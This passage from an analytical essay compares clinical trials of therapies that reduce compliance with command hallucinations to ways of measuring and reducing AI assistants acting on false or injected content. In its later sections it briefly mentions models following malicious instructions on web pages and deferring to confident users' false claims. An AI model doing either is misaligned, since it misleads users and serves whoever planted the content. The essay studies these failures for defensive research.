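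Some of the benefit may have come from 19 hours of sympathetic attention, since the comparison group received nothing in its place. Birchwood and colleagues reply that attention alone should have improved many outcomes, whereas only compliance and perceived power changed. This is reasonable, though attention might affect behaviour more than symptoms. Participants also knew whether they had received the therapy, and those who had might have been more reluctant to admit obeying a voice. Interviews with carers and a search of care records reduce this risk but don't eliminate it. However, the outcome measure could also miss real benefits, because someone who went from harming themselves every week to doing so once in nine months still counted as fully compliant.

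### How much of the effect ran through perceived power

Birchwood and colleagues had earlier tested the therapy on 38 people in the West Midlands, with more striking results. After six months, 14% of the therapy group and 39% of the usual-care group had complied at least partly with a severe command. The voices' perceived power fell by more than ten points in the therapy group and hardly changed in the usual-care group. One participant still heard the voices but had concluded that they could do no harm. Voices became less frequent in the therapy group for a time, but by 12 months the groups no longer differed significantly in how often they heard voices.

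When the researchers adjusted for perceived power in that trial, the difference in compliance between the groups was no longer significant. But they measured power and compliance at the same time. A person who disobeys a voice and comes to no harm may conclude that it is weak, so lower perceived power could be a result of resisting the voice as well as a cause.

*The COMMAND trial of cognitive therapy to prevent harmful compliance*, which reports the larger trial, used how powerful people believed their voices were at nine months to explain their compliance over the next nine months. Its mediation analysis, the same kind Kumaran and colleagues applied to a model's confidence, gave these estimates.

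| Route from therapy to compliance | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Through perceived power | 0.763 | 0.456 to 0.939 |
| By any other route | 0.526 | 0.215 to 1.503 |
| Total | 0.402 | 0.153 to 0.998 |

The effects of the two routes multiply to give the total effect. On a logarithmic scale, where they add, perceived power accounts for about 30% of the total. The paper states at one point that no direct effect remained after accounting for perceived power. But its estimate of the direct effect is more than twice as large as the mediated one, though too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The researchers could not show mediation when they used only the single question about overall power instead of the full scale.

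The trial randomised who received the therapy, but not who came to see their voice as weaker. The analysis adjusts for the treatment centre and for a combination of eleven measures taken at the start, including childhood abuse, depression and beliefs about the voice, but not for compliance with the voice during the first nine months. Someone who began resisting in those months might have come to see the voice as weaker by month nine and kept resisting afterwards, even if the change in belief did not help them resist.

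Some independent evidence supports the theory. Belief that the voice was all-powerful was the best single predictor of compliance at 18 months among 30 characteristics measured at the start. Medas and Georgiades reviewed 56 studies and also found that people with this belief were more likely to comply. But they list it among the factors associated with resistance too, so belief in the voice's power can't be the whole explanation. People also tend to obey voices they consider kind. The participants in COMMAND mostly heard hostile voices, with average scores at the start of 13 out of 18 for malevolence and 3 out of 18 for benevolence. A therapy that removes the fear of punishment might do little for someone who obeys a voice because they trust it.

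### Noticing a voice without believing or obeying it

The aim of acceptance and commitment therapy is closer to holding false content without acting on it. Patients practise observing a voice or thought with some detachment, taking it less literally, and choosing what to do according to their own goals. Thomas, Shawyer and colleagues (2014), in *A randomised controlled trial of acceptance and commitment therapy (ACT) for psychosis*, explain that the therapy does not try to remove symptoms or argue with the beliefs behind them.

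Shawyer, Farhall and colleagues (2012), in *A randomised controlled trial of acceptance-based cognitive behavioural therapy for command hallucinations*, tested this approach combined with cognitive therapy. They assigned 43 people to 15 sessions of either the treatment or befriending, in which a therapist chats with the patient about everyday subjects. The trial's entry in the Australian and New Zealand registry, ANZCTR's *Treatment of Resistant Command Hallucinations* (2005), lists compliance with commands as a primary outcome.

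Patients who had the treatment felt that their command hallucinations had improved more than the other group did, but assessors who did not know which group each patient was in found no significant difference on any primary or secondary outcome. Both groups seemed to do better than people on a waiting list.

Acceptance may still reduce compliance. Thomas and colleagues, several of whom ran the trial, acknowledge that it was much too small, and Birchwood and colleagues point out that few of its participants were complying with commands in the first place. The comparison was also harder than in COMMAND, because the control group received befriending, which gave them the same amount of a therapist's time. If befriending itself helps, part of COMMAND's effect might also have come from contact with a therapist. A trial comparing COMMAND's therapy with befriending would help test this.

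Earlier trials of acceptance therapy had looked promising. In *The use of acceptance and commitment therapy to prevent the rehospitalization* (2002), Bach and Hayes gave four sessions of the therapy to half of 80 hospital patients with psychosis. Over the next four months, 20% of the treated patients returned to hospital, compared with 40% of the others. The treated patients were less likely to say their symptoms had gone, and those who still reported symptoms were less likely to be readmitted. Thomas and colleagues suggest that patients in the comparison group more often denied symptoms they still had. A clinician who counted reported symptoms would have concluded that the treatment had made people worse.

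*Acceptance and Commitment Therapy for psychosis* (Bach, Gaudiano and colleagues, 2013) combined this trial with a similar one and attributed the lower readmission rate to patients finding their symptoms less believable. However, neither trial had masked assessors or a comparison treatment such as befriending, and patients return to hospital for many reasons besides obeying a voice. *Acceptance and commitment therapy for psychosis* (Shawyer, Farhall and colleagues, 2018) compared acceptance therapy with befriending in 96 people and found no difference in overall mental state. Hallucinations caused less distress at follow-up in the acceptance group, but measures of acceptance had not improved more than with befriending, so it is unclear whether the therapy worked in the intended way.

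### Trials since COMMAND

Later research has mostly measured how distressing or severe voices are, and less often whether people obey them. The largest recent trial is AVATAR2, which Garety, Edwards and colleagues (2024) report in *Digital AVATAR therapy for distressing voices in psychosis*. Each patient designs a face and voice on a computer to match the voice they hear, then practises standing up to it with a therapist's support. Among 345 people, both a brief and an extended version reduced distress at 16 weeks, but the benefit was no longer significant at 28 weeks.

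Both versions also made the voice seem less powerful to patients at 16 weeks, and patients scored higher on a questionnaire about acting independently of their voices. Garety and colleagues do not report compliance with commands, so the trial can't show whether the change in perceived power affected harmful behaviour. The extended version also made voices somewhat less frequent. *Audio Visual Assisted Therapy Aid for Refractory Auditory Hallucinations (AVATAR) therapy*, which pools eight trials with 978 participants, also found a small reduction in frequency. If patients who had this therapy did obey less, hearing voices less often might be part of the reason.

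Hayward, Berry and colleagues (2026), in *Increasing access to CBT for psychosis patients*, tested a short course of guided self-help for voices, delivered by briefly trained assistant psychologists, and found no significant reduction in distress among 135 people. None of these trials repeats COMMAND's test of harmful compliance, so the best evidence that therapy can reduce obedience without reducing voices still comes from COMMAND, which was moderately large, and its small predecessor.

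### Separate measurements for models

COMMAND's results are informative because the researchers measured the voices, the beliefs about them and the resulting behaviour separately. If they had measured only the voices, they would have found no benefit. Evaluators of the travel assistant can separate their measurements in the same way.

| | COMMAND | Travel assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Content | How often the voice occurs | How often the assistant writes that Sydney is the capital |
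| Recognition | No separate result | Its answer in a separate chat, or a truth probe |
| Authority | Perceived power of the voice | How much the source of the claim changes what the assistant does |
| Action | Full compliance with a severe command | Where the applications go |

Birchwood and colleagues did not report insight separately, so some participants may have believed throughout that the voice was a real being and merely stopped fearing it. The trial therefore shows that people can act on a voice less while it continues, but not that recognising the voice as a hallucination stops them from acting on it.

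A command also differs from the Sydney sentence because it is neither true nor false. The false claim is that somebody is speaking and can punish disobedience. The nearest equivalent for a model is a malicious instruction on a web page, which models sometimes follow even though they flag it as an attack in a separate test.

### Authority as a target

Developers usually try to correct what a model believes, or train it to object. COMMAND suggests they could also reduce the authority that a piece of content has over the model's actions. Authority clearly affects how models behave. GPT-5.1 went along with far more false claims when the user claimed to know the topic, and official-looking figures made some models more willing to answer, even when irrelevant.

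Researchers could study this by keeping the Sydney sentence the same and varying whether it comes from the user, a government-style web page, the operator's instructions or the assistant's own earlier reply. They could then train the assistant to check claims about addresses whatever their source, and test whether fewer forms go to the wrong address while the sentence still appears. They would also need to include true claims, because an assistant that distrusted every source would be useless.

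Such an experiment would also need controls, as COMMAND did. Suppose the assistant misaddresses 30% of forms at random. If developers collect 300 failures, retrain the assistant and run those forms again, about 210 will come out right even if the training did nothing. They should therefore rerun the same forms on the original assistant and on a copy given an equal amount of unrelated training, which would serve the same purpose as befriending.

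### Where the comparison fails

Patients who hear voices are often afraid of them and may obey to escape a threat. Models are not known to have experiences, and nothing suggests that the travel assistant writes "Sydney" on a form out of fear. There is therefore no reason to expect a therapy that works by relieving fear to work on a system that may have none. For a model, a source's "authority" can only mean how much its content influences what the model does. If anything, a model that accepts a confident user's mistake is more like a patient who obeys a voice they trust, and COMMAND included few such patients.

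Self-reports are also much less dependable for models than for patients. When patients completed the power scale twice, a week apart, their scores correlated at 0.82. A model's account of itself can change a lot with the prompt. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that a model was much more likely to report injected concepts when the prompt included a document about introspection. Asking the assistant how much it trusts government web pages would therefore reveal little. It would be better to change the source of a claim and see what the assistant does.

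Researchers can read and change a model's internal states directly, whereas Birchwood and colleagues could influence perceived power only by talking to patients, and had to infer its role from statistics. With a model, researchers could look for a direction in the activations that represents how reliable a source is, shift the activations along it while leaving the claim unchanged, and run the same form with and without the shift. They could repeat this thousands of times on identical copies, which would not differ at the start the way two groups of patients might if one happened to be recovering faster. They would still have to check that the shift changed only the source's apparent reliability, since steering can also damage a model's general abilities or directly affect its choice of answer.
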